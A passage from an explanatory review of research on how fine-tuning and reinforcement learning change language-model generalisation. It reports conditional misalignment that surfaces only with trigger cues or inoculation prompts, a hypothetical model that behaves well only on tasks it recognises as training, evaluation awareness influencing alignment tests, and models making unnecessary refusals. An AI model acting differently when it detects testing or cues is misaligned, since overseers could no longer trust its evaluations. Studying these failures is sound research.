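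The training data's influence appeared in the activations too. Zhang and colleagues recorded how fine-tuning changed the activations for training prompts, then used the 128 main directions of change to reconstruct the changes for test prompts. The reconstructions were close, with cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9, so fine-tuning had changed both sets of activations along largely the same directions. The reconstructions were closest for test prompts whose activations already resembled those of the training prompts. This resemblance explained about 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality at a middle layer, but only about 26% near the output. Resemblance to random directions explained about 3% at the middle layer.

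So even when misalignment seems to be everywhere, prompts that resemble the training data are likely to show more of it. There was already some sign of this in the original experiment, where, as Dubiński and colleagues note, rewriting the test prompts to evoke a coding context raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%.

### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies for emergent misalignment remove the harmful behaviour or only confine it to prompts that resemble the harmful training data. They call the second outcome *conditional misalignment*.

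The first experiments mixed harmful recipes with harmless ones in the training data. The harmful recipes were for fish dishes and included a poisonous ingredient, while the harmless ones were for other dishes. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. It also matched the original model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But when a user claimed to be bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. When a user asked how to make quick money "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were.

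Dubiński and colleagues then returned to insecure code. In one experiment, they mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations. In another, they trained on the insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. They also retested the educational control from the original research. The cue in the first two experiments was a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. For the educational control, it was a note saying that the user was preparing class materials and had a legitimate purpose.

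| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
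| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

When just a tenth of the data was helpful conversations, the bad behaviour almost disappeared from the standard test. It fell much less when the cue was present. For GPT-4o, the rate with the cue was nearly the same whether insecure code made up 20% or 90% of the mixture, and on some questions adding more insecure code even lowered that rate.

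The educational result shows that a legitimate request does not always prevent misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers even with the note about class materials, so the note alone did not cause the harmful answers. The effect also depends on the model, because GPT-4o trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the same note.

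Later training on helpful conversations worked far better than mixing. The remaining rate of 0.41% was about ten times the rate without the cue, but it represents only about ten of 2,400 answers, since three models each answered eight questions 100 times.

### Why mixing and later training differ

A simple invented model suggests why the order of training matters. Let c be 1 when a prompt contains the cue and 0 when it does not, and let the probability of a harmful answer be σ(b + wc), where σ is the same logistic function as in the bandit. The number b is the general tendency to give harmful answers, and w is the extra tendency when the cue is present. Each harmful training example contains the cue, and each benign one lacks it. One gradient step then changes the two numbers as follows:

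$$\text{harmful example: } \Delta b = \Delta w = \eta\,[1-\sigma(b+w)]$$

$$\text{benign example: } \Delta b = -\eta\,\sigma(b), \qquad \Delta w = 0$$

Training on harmful examples alone raises b and w equally, so the model becomes more harmful everywhere and most harmful with the cue. When benign examples are mixed in, they hold b down while the harmful ones keep raising w, so the model's behaviour depends increasingly on the cue. Later benign training lowers b but doesn't change w. Because b contributes to every answer, the harmful rate falls both with and without the cue.

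In this model, the cue multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $e^w$, which we can estimate from the GPT-4o experiments. In the original research, the cue raised the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by about 7. After later benign training the factor was about 10, which is much the same given how few harmful answers remained. In the mixture with 20% insecure code it was more than 70. The comparison is rough because the cues were not identical across these experiments, but it fits the idea that mixing strengthens the dependence on the cue, while later benign training mainly lowers the general tendency to give harmful answers.

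Dubiński and colleagues likewise suggest that fine-tuning has an unconditional and a conditional component. The simple model omits another of their findings, that the data limited when the behaviour appeared but not how broad it was. When the cue was present, the behaviour included harmful advice and extreme views on subjects unrelated to code.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction requesting or permitting the unwanted trait to the training prompts, and developers leave it out in deployment. If the instruction already makes the unwanted answers probable, training on them should produce only a small gradient and change the model's general tendencies less. Anthropic researchers have reported large reductions in misalignment with this method and have started using it to train Claude.

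Because the instruction accompanies every harmful example, it could also become a cue. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Including this prompt in training greatly reduced misalignment when the test had no system prompt. Misaligned answers returned, at rates of up to 31%, when the researchers added other system prompts. The original prompt also produced them, which is unsurprising because it asks for malice. But even harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" produced misaligned answers, which they did not do in the original GPT-4.1 or in a model trained on secure code.

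Another experiment used a dataset that led GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. It contained 90 questions with answers that matched his biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. When a test question used that format, the model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers. The inoculated models were trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When this prompt was absent at test time, seven of ten inoculated models gave the name in at most 1% of answers. When it was present, the rate was close to 100%, much higher than without inoculation.

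The other triggers were hard to predict. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some copies but raised the rate to 90% in others. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back. General misalignment changed less. It fell from 11% without inoculation to 6% with it, but rose to 13% when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every copy, except when the test prompt closely resembled that inoculation prompt. These experiments therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often it typically does.

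Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the same prompt was present at test time, 21.6% of answers were misaligned after training on another model's wrong answers, compared with 11.6% after training on GPT-4.1's own. Prompts similar or opposite to the original no longer had any effect after GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers. Training Qwen3-32B on its own wrong answers did not help.

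The second change was to include written reasoning before each answer. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this lowered the rate with the original prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. Much of the improvement may not have come from the reasoning itself, because deleting the reasoning from the data but keeping its empty markers still lowered the rate to 6.3%.

These experiments all used supervised training. Anthropic used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where the model also learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning, and these two differences may partly explain Anthropic's better results. Dubiński and colleagues still consider all the methods they tested potentially useful, because the methods often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and reduce it on others.

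### Cues in ordinary post-training data

Models can learn to tie behaviour to a cue without any harmful training data. Developers combine many datasets for post-training, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour and each with its own patterns of wording and formatting. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to choose a behaviour based on these patterns in the prompt. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question led it to contradict the user.

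Murray and colleagues wrote a program to find such failures. It combines up to five prompt features, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and has a language model write a prompt that fits them. A judge scores the reply for a chosen fault, and the program then selects the features of high-scoring prompts more often. After several rounds, the researchers kept 75 results for each model and fault.

The researchers found misplaced behaviour in every model they tested. The share of results showing unwarranted contradiction ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 85% for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The share showing unnecessary refusals was 1% for Opus 4.5 and 100% for four other models. Because the program searches for failures, these figures do not measure how often users would meet them. But when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled many replies, the fault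 generally recurred in tens of per cent of them.

The developers of Tülu 3 have published its training data, so Murray and colleagues could look for the sources of its habits.

| Feature of the prompt | Misplaced behaviour | Pattern in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Writes code that nobody requested | "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset |
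| A question about who made an AI model | Says that Ai2 made other companies' models | 220 prompts teach the model that Ai2 made it |
| LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics | Invents the output of a Python mathematics tool it cannot use | One dataset has LaTeX in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in other mathematics data, and uses the tool in 65% of its answers |
| Labels such as "Context:" | Gives very short answers without reasoning | Data-extraction tasks use these labels and ask for replies such as "yes" or "no" |

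Two of these habits affected test scores. Adding LaTeX to mathematics questions, without changing their meaning, increased Tülu 3's use of the imaginary tool by 50% and lowered its accuracy. The habit persisted through later reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Rewriting 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of the data-extraction tasks shortened Tülu 3's answers by 70% on average and reduced accuracy by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had not trained on Tülu 3's data, changed only slightly on the same questions.

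These comparisons establish a correlation with patterns in the data, so Murray and colleagues tested for a cause by changing the data and retraining the model. About 250 of Tülu 3's training prompts ask when someone invented something they did not, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answers correct the mistake. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers reduced these false denials by either removing some of the corrections or adding questions with true premises. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

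Like the reversed-cue examples in the earlier two-feature model, the added questions separated the form of the question from the reason to disagree. Other data also mattered. The 250 prompts belonged to a set of about 11,000 that taught the model to challenge users, and leaving out the whole set lowered the model's general tendency to contradict.

### Disputes over measurement

Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust as the early results suggested. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model broadly misaligned. In the second, about 40 safe examples greatly reduced misaligned answers, and the model stayed aligned through the third stage. A little safe training appeared both to reverse the misalignment and to prevent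 its return.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues gave both sets similar lengths, further risky training made the realigned model misaligned again. Some of the apparent protection had therefore come from the difference in length. They also failed to find the consistent change in fine-tuned weights that earlier research had reported at the start of misalignment. Their evidence comes from one model and mostly one dataset, and they do not deny that the effect exists. Their result is a strong reason to match the length and style of harmful and harmless data before drawing conclusions about their content.

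The scoring raises other problems. Nadaf noticed that the judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so with a cut-off at 30, the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often the judge chose one particular number. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Gupta and co-workers showing that the same answers give substantially different rates under other judges or cut-offs. The usual scores also do not distinguish a model that has become harmful from one that has become less capable.

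Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark to address these problems. It measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, hallucination and dangerous content, using 3,202 test items and two judges. It excludes items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, checks capability separately, and compares nearly all the harmful datasets with benign versions that use the same prompts. For each behaviour, it reports

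$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

where r is the rate of the behaviour before or after fine-tuning. A rise from 60% to 70% therefore counts as 0.25, because it covers a quarter of the remaining room for increase.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, which gave 104 combinations. The traditional eight-question score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average change across behaviours, so it measures the overall size of the effect, but it was much less informative about which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical traditional scores, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with about 0.07 from sampling noise alone. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of zero on the traditional questions but still raised discrimination by 0.18.

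A model that scores zero on eight general questions may still be misaligned when a cue is present, or may have learned a behaviour that none of the questions tests. Even the new benchmark's results are somewhat ambiguous, because it excludes incoherent answers and fine-tuning made every model less coherent. Each combination also used only one training run.

### What determines the scope

The benchmark also shows that the starting model matters. Averaged over the same 13 datasets, the change ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B. Both extremes are hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched and Ministral-3-14B lost nearly 7 percentage points of capability. But the six models in between still ranged from 0.079 to 0.306, so how broadly a dataset changes behaviour depends partly on the tendencies a model had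 before fine-tuning.

The trainer's name for the task had no comparable influence. "Coding data" described the insecure code, the secure code and the educational version equally well, yet the three had different effects. Ai2's developers intended 220 prompts to teach one model about its own origin, but the model applied the lesson to other companies' models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Few people would call these answers harmful, yet training on them caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted answers did. A label can matter if it appears in the prompts, as the educational purpose did, because it is then part of the training data.

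The evidence is strongest for the influence of the data, since Dubiński and colleagues and Murray and colleagues changed the data mixture and saw the scope of the behaviour change. Most of the evidence for the influence of the model's earlier tendencies is correlational, apart from Nadaf's intervention in a single model. Another objection, from research cited in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, is that narrow datasets are a poor stand-in for full training, which mixes many kinds of data. This objection applies most to models trained on insecure code alone, less to models trained on mixtures, and hardly at all to Tülu 3, whose habits came from a full post-training set of about 940,000 examples.

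Developers cannot yet predict the scope of a behaviour, even when they know what influences it. Researchers could guess that a coding template would act as a cue after training on code, but it would have been much harder to guess that an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character would bring back the Hitler persona.

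## Reinforcement learning on language models

Most of the fine-tuning experiments used supervised training, which can teach a model something it would never have written, whereas reinforcement learning uses only answers that the model itself produces. An agent in a maze also learns from its own attempts, but it can start from random weights because it has only a few moves to choose from and reaches the goal by accident often enough to learn. A language model picks each *token* (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of many thousands, and random text would almost never solve a mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning works on language models because earlier training has already made good answers fairly probable. The starting model therefore limits what reinforcement learning can teach, since an answer that the model never produces contributes nothing to an update.

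### How the starting model limits the result

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the usual objective as

$$U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{c}\,r(x,y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y the policy's answer and r the reward. The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before reinforcement learning, and a larger c makes this penalty count for more. By a standard result, the best policy under this objective is

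$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/c}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/c}$, or about 22,000 for c = 0.1. That turns a success rate of 3.5% into 99.9%, but a success rate of one in a million into only about 2%.

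Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than reweight existing answers in this way. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises evidence that trained models do better than the original models when given a few attempts at each problem, but that the original models often catch up when given many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 512 attempts, so training may only have raised p. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), however, cites experiments in which long training produced behaviour that extensive sampling from the original model had not revealed. It also notes that with ordinary pretrained models, researchers usually cannot tell whether a behaviour was absent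 before training or just rare.

### Training as selection among policies

Barzdukas and colleagues analyse the case where training does nothing except reweight. They treat the language model as a mixture of N fixed policies:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x) = w_1\,\pi_1(y\mid x) + w_2\,\pi_2(y\mid x) + \dots + w_N\,\pi_N(y\mid x)$$

For each prompt, the model in effect draws policy i with probability $w_i$ and answers as that policy would. The weights add up to 1, and each is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, where $\eta_i$ is a score for policy i. Training can change only these scores. If $r_i$ is the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks, following the gradient gives

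$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R), \qquad \bar R = \sum_j w_j r_j$$

A policy's score therefore rises if its reward is above the mixture's average and falls if it is below, at a rate proportional to the policy's current weight.

Their proposition assumes that the policies do not all earn the same reward, and it has two parts:

1. The weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward shrinks to zero.
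2. If two policies both earn the highest reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps growing.

The proof of the second part uses $v_i = e^{-\eta_i}$, which is large when policy $i$ is unlikely. For two policies that both earn the highest reward, the values of $v_i$ shrink while the difference between them stays constant, so their ratio grows.

Only rewards on the training tasks enter these equations. A policy can take over the whole mixture while behaving badly on every other task.

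### Alice and Bob

In their experiment with two invented characters, the researchers built such a mixture in a language model, Google's Gemma 3 1B Instruct. They took multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark and added a line above each one labelling it distribution A or distribution B. The same questions appeared under both labels. In the fine-tuning data, Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the reverse. Each answer began with the character's name, so the researchers could tell which policy the model was following.

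Each of the 375 questions appeared with all four combinations of label and character, making 1,500 examples. After this supervised stage, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whichever label it saw. If the researchers began the answer with one of the names, the model continued as that character.

The reinforcement learning stage used 480 prompts, all labelled A, and rewarded correct answers regardless of the name the model used. The model still learned to answer almost always as Alice, because only Alice's answers could be correct. This explains why, as reported earlier, average accuracy over five runs rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. Training on label B instead led the model to answer as Bob and reduced accuracy under label A to zero.

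The original Gemma model scored 65.1% on the same test, so the gain under label A roughly returned the model to its original ability. Training had removed the refusals under label A and made the model always refuse under the other label.

Accuracy under label A should roughly double if Alice's share doubles, but it rose by less than 60%. Barzdukas and colleagues traced the shortfall to their tests, which always took the most probable token and so magnified small imbalances in the mixture. In preliminary tests with ordinary sampling, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

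They also varied the design:

| Variation | Accuracy on the trained tasks | Accuracy on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |
| Wrong answers in place of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two different question sets, without labels | 17.2% → 34.3% | 36.5% → 0% |
| Language of reasoning in place of names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

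The last two rows show that the effect does not require artificial labels or names. In the version without labels, the model could still distinguish the two question sets by content and format. In the language version, one policy reasoned in English and answered only under label A, while the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only under label B. Rewarding correct answers under label B raised the share of Chinese reasoning under label A from 40% to 95%, although no reward depended on the language. This version was harder to build because the supervised stage produced a stable mixture only after the researchers revised how they made the reasoning examples.

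Each character's behaviour depends on the label, but the model chooses the character regardless of the label, so an update that favours Alice under label A also favours her under label B. This choice resembles the action prior that Chen and colleagues found after unbalanced training. As with conditional misalignment, a developer who tested only prompts like those in training would see nothing wrong.

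### Six tasks and four years

A larger version used six labels, A to F, and twenty policies, one for each possible set of three labels. Each policy answered under its three labels and refused under the other three. The researchers then trained the model on labels A, D and F. Only one policy answered under all three, while nine others answered under two of them and earned about two-thirds as much reward. As the proposition predicts, the model settled on the policy that answered under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% under A, D and F, and fell to zero under B, C and E.

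The calendar version replaced the labels with the years 2024 to 2027. Each of three policies had a different cut-off year, 2024, 2025 or 2026, and answered questions up to that year but refused later ones. The supervised data favoured the 2024 cut-off, which the model initially chose 78% of the time. After reinforcement learning on questions marked 2025, it chose the 2025 cut-off 81% of the time. After more training on 2026, it chose the 2026 cut-off 96% of the time. Accuracy improved for each year as the researchers trained on it, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

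Barzdukas and colleagues had in mind a hypothetical misaligned model that behaves well only on tasks it recognises as training tasks. Further training might teach it to recognise those tasks more accurately without changing what it does elsewhere. Some researchers have proposed *online training*, meaning frequent updates on recent tasks from deployment, to protect against distribution shift. The calendar experiment illustrates how a model could improve with every such update and still fail on the next year's tasks. However, the experiment reproduces only the misaligned model's outward behaviour, and does not require a model that plans or deceives.

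They also caution that the construction is deliberately simple and artificial, and that natural failures may not look much like it. They found it difficult to remove several of the artificial features at once. Their results show that this kind of generalisation failure can occur despite successful training, but not how often it does.

### The policy that the mixture left out

The choice of policies matters most in these experiments. No policy in the first experiment answers under both labels, and none in the calendar experiment answers questions from 2027, so reweighting the policies could not have produced the behaviour a developer would want. The original Gemma model answered under both labels until the supervised stage trained it not to.

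Suppose the mixture had also contained Carol, who answers correctly under every label. Carol and Alice earn the same reward on prompts labelled A, so the training data cannot distinguish them. The second part of the proposition then implies that training favours whichever starts with more weight.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob start with 45% each and Carol with 10%. Solving the equations shows that when Bob's share has fallen to 1%, Alice has about 96% and Carol about 3%, even though Carol's answers earned as much as Alice's. If Carol had started ahead of Alice, the advantage would have gone to her. A pretrained model may well give Carol a large share, which would make the failure much less likely than in these experiments.

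Training on both labels would break the tie, because only Carol earns the full reward under both.

### When training includes both kinds of problem

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) studies selection when the training data do include both kinds of problem. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers renamed, so a model cannot rely directly on familiar sums. In *evaluation* problems, the model is given a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result, while in *inversion* problems it is given the result and must find the starting number.

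A model can reason forward, applying the operations in order, or backward, undoing them from the end. Either method can solve both evaluation and inversion problems, but forward reasoning suits evaluation and backward reasoning suits inversion. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on short problems with worked solutions that used only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning, or a random choice of the two. They then used reinforcement learning on longer problems, rewarding correct final answers.

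| Reasoning in the supervised data | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The figures are accuracy on the longer problems before and after reinforcement learning. A model that had seen only one method improved, if at all, only on the problems suited to that method, and it never found the other method. The model that had seen both methods chose between them at random at first, but within about 40 training steps it learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation problems and backward reasoning for inversion problems.

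The model was choosing its method according to context, and it still did so when the training mixture was unbalanced. When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, accuracy was still nearly perfect and the share of forward solutions matched the share of evaluation problems. In the bandit, an 80/20 mixture produced a policy that ignored context. Several differences could explain this. The language model's two kinds of problem are worded clearly differently, it initially tried both methods on each kind, and the unsuitable method usually failed. In the bandit, the worse action still earned two-thirds of the better action's reward.

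The result comes from one small model and one family of problems, so it may not hold more widely. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning settled on a single format or strategy from pretraining, and in one of those the surviving format was not always the best. But their own experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select different behaviours for different contexts if the starting model tries the right behaviours and the training problems reward using each in the right context.

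### How probable a behaviour must be at the start

In the mixture equations, a rare policy gains weight slowly even when it gets the highest reward. Suppose there are two policies, one that always gets a reward of 1 and one that always gets 0. If the better policy starts with a weight of 10%, it takes about 7 units of time to reach 50%. From 1% it takes about 54, and from 0.1% about 506. As in the bandit, training on real batches takes even longer, because they may contain no examples of the rare behaviour.

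Clay and colleagues tested this dependence by rewarding models for producing one exact quotation from a film. They compared each original model with a copy first fine-tuned to produce the quotation more often. The percentages are how often each model produced the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Original model | Copy fine-tuned towards the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
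| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |

A third set of copies, trained to avoid the quotation, started at 0.00% and stayed there. The largest model in the table failed completely in its original form, so size did not make up for a missing behaviour. The researchers changed the starting probability themselves, so these results are good evidence that the starting probability strongly affects the outcome.

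A more informative reward can help. When the reward also gave credit for text that came close to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with a 3.9% success rate on one problem from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2%. Another language model then gave partial credit for any of five steps in the correct solution, and the success rate reached 92.2%.

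Clay and colleagues conclude that the limit comes from sparse rewards and that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour with almost no support in the starting model. The mathematics result supports a weaker conclusion, because the starting model already solved the problem in about 5 of 128 attempts and the researchers designed the partial credit around the known solution. A copy trained to avoid the right answer earned increasing partial credit but never reached the answer. Starting probability does not fully explain the results, because 3.5% was enough for the quotation under a sparse reward, while 3.9% was not enough for the mathematics problem.

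Clay and colleagues also trained models on random rewards, unrelated to the quality of the answers. The effect depended on the prompts. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, an OLMo 3 model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 86% to about 32%. Its score fell only from about 65% to 62% on a test of general knowledge, and from about 79% to 77% on a test of following instructions. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three scores collapsed.

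Random rewards can also appear to help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics after training with them on a narrow set of mathematics prompts, probably because the rewards reinforced answers it already gave often, which tended to be right. So even when the reward carries no information about which answers are right, the sampled prompts and the model's initial tendencies influence what changes and where. The narrow and broad prompt sets also differed in how often each prompt recurred, so breadth alone may not explain the difference in results.

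### Learning when to trust the evidence

A model's habits sometimes conflict with information in its prompt. For example, a coding agent may call a function as it appeared in pretraining data and get an error. The error could be accidental, or the function may have changed since then. Reinforcement learning might strengthen the familiar action, since that action usually earns the reward.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika et al., 2026) tested this with small language models trained from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed attempt produces the same message in both kinds of game.

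If a share ν of locks has changed, the probability that this lock has changed after the key has failed k times is

$$b(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

If only one attempt remains, the key opens the chest with probability 0.8(1 − b) and the hammer with probability b, so switching to the hammer is better once b exceeds 4/9, or about 0.44. With ν = 5%, b exceeds this threshold after the second failure.

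The games in the pretraining data came from a scripted player that switched with probability b(k). The models learned this habit very accurately, and reinforcement learning then changed it:

| Share of changed locks | Failures of the key | Probability that the lock has changed | Choice of hammer before training | Choice of hammer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
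| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Before training, the models hedged in proportion to the evidence. Afterwards they moved towards whichever action was more likely to succeed, because the reward depended on good choices, not accurate probabilities. The second failure raised the use of the hammer from 22% to 56% before training, and from 10% to 77% after it. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

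### How many successes it takes

The models could learn this only if they already tried the hammer at the right moment. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made such switches rarer in the pretraining games and repeated the experiment. When 1 in 23 decisions after two failures in pretraining was a switch, 9 of 10 runs that used small groups of attempts learned to switch. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. In those runs the key kept earning rewards, and training cut the models' small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

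Near the boundary, most runs either succeeded or failed completely. The games had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch tools on all nine rules, 138 on none, and 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures. Updates from some obstacles thus changed behaviour on others, which was the desired kind of spillover.

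To predict which runs would succeed, the researchers looked at how the algorithm, GRPO, learns. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average for that group. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the group provides no gradient. A group can teach switching only if at least one attempt switches and wins. Let $q_i$ be the original model's probability of doing so on problem i, N the number of attempts in a group, and R the number of times training presents each problem. The expected number of successful groups is then

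$$D = \sum_i R\left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right]$$

Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch rose with the expected number of successful groups, from about 10% with 10 groups to 50% with about 35 and about 90% with 80.

The formula explains why larger groups did worse on the same budget. A run of 102,400 attempts can have 25,600 groups of 4 or 400 groups of 256. If 5% of the locks are changed, only about 20 of the 400 problems need the hammer, so at most about 20 groups can teach the switch, however many attempts each contains. Only 1 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 256, compared with 9 of 10 with groups of 4. When the same 400 problems were presented eight times, all 10 runs succeeded.

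Whether a switch was too rare to learn therefore depended on the amount of training. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, and the formula had predicted 15.1. Restarting was a poor use of extra training because it discarded the run's progress. When the researchers split one budget into eight restarts, 3 of 10 seeds produced a successful run, compared with 9 of 10 for a single long run.

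The threshold of 35 is specific to these games and this training method. Lower learning rates roughly doubled or tripled it, but the number of successful groups still predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems did. The main models had only 10.7 million parameters, and the largest had 85 million. The researchers also examined OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model. After one failure, it switched tools less often when its habit was stronger, but it could not play whole games reliably enough to test the formula.

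### Sensitivity to the wrong differences

The key-and-hammer experiment is strong evidence that learned policies can respond to context. The same training made a model less likely to use the hammer after one failure and more likely to use it after two, which a fixed preference for one tool could not explain. The only relevant difference between the two cases was a line of text.

But training can also make behaviour depend on differences that designers wanted the model to ignore. The labels above ARC-Easy questions were irrelevant to the answers, but after training they determined whether the model answered at all. Measurements suggest that *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a less artificial example. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activations of all six open models it examined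 distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations. An internal distinction need not affect behaviour, but *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

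## Experiments that change what training rewards or shows

If the argument is right, developers should be able to change how a model generalises without changing the answers they train it to give. They could change the prompts that accompany those answers, or choose tasks in which the reward depends on a feature of the context.

Sometimes training tasks link context and reward by accident. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which harmful and harmless prompts came in different writing styles. Models trained with reinforcement learning learned to rely on style instead of whether a request was harmful. The article recommends balanced data without hidden correlations. Other researchers have deliberately changed the link between context and training signal, which makes it easier to identify what caused the change in behaviour.

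### Rewarding notes for what they make possible later

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a grid game in which the player has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The player has four move commands, whose meanings change between environments. The commands can be assigned to directions in 24 ways, and the map doesn't show which assignment is in use. If there are holes on three sides of the starting square, a player who doesn't know the assignment has a three in four chance of losing on the first move.

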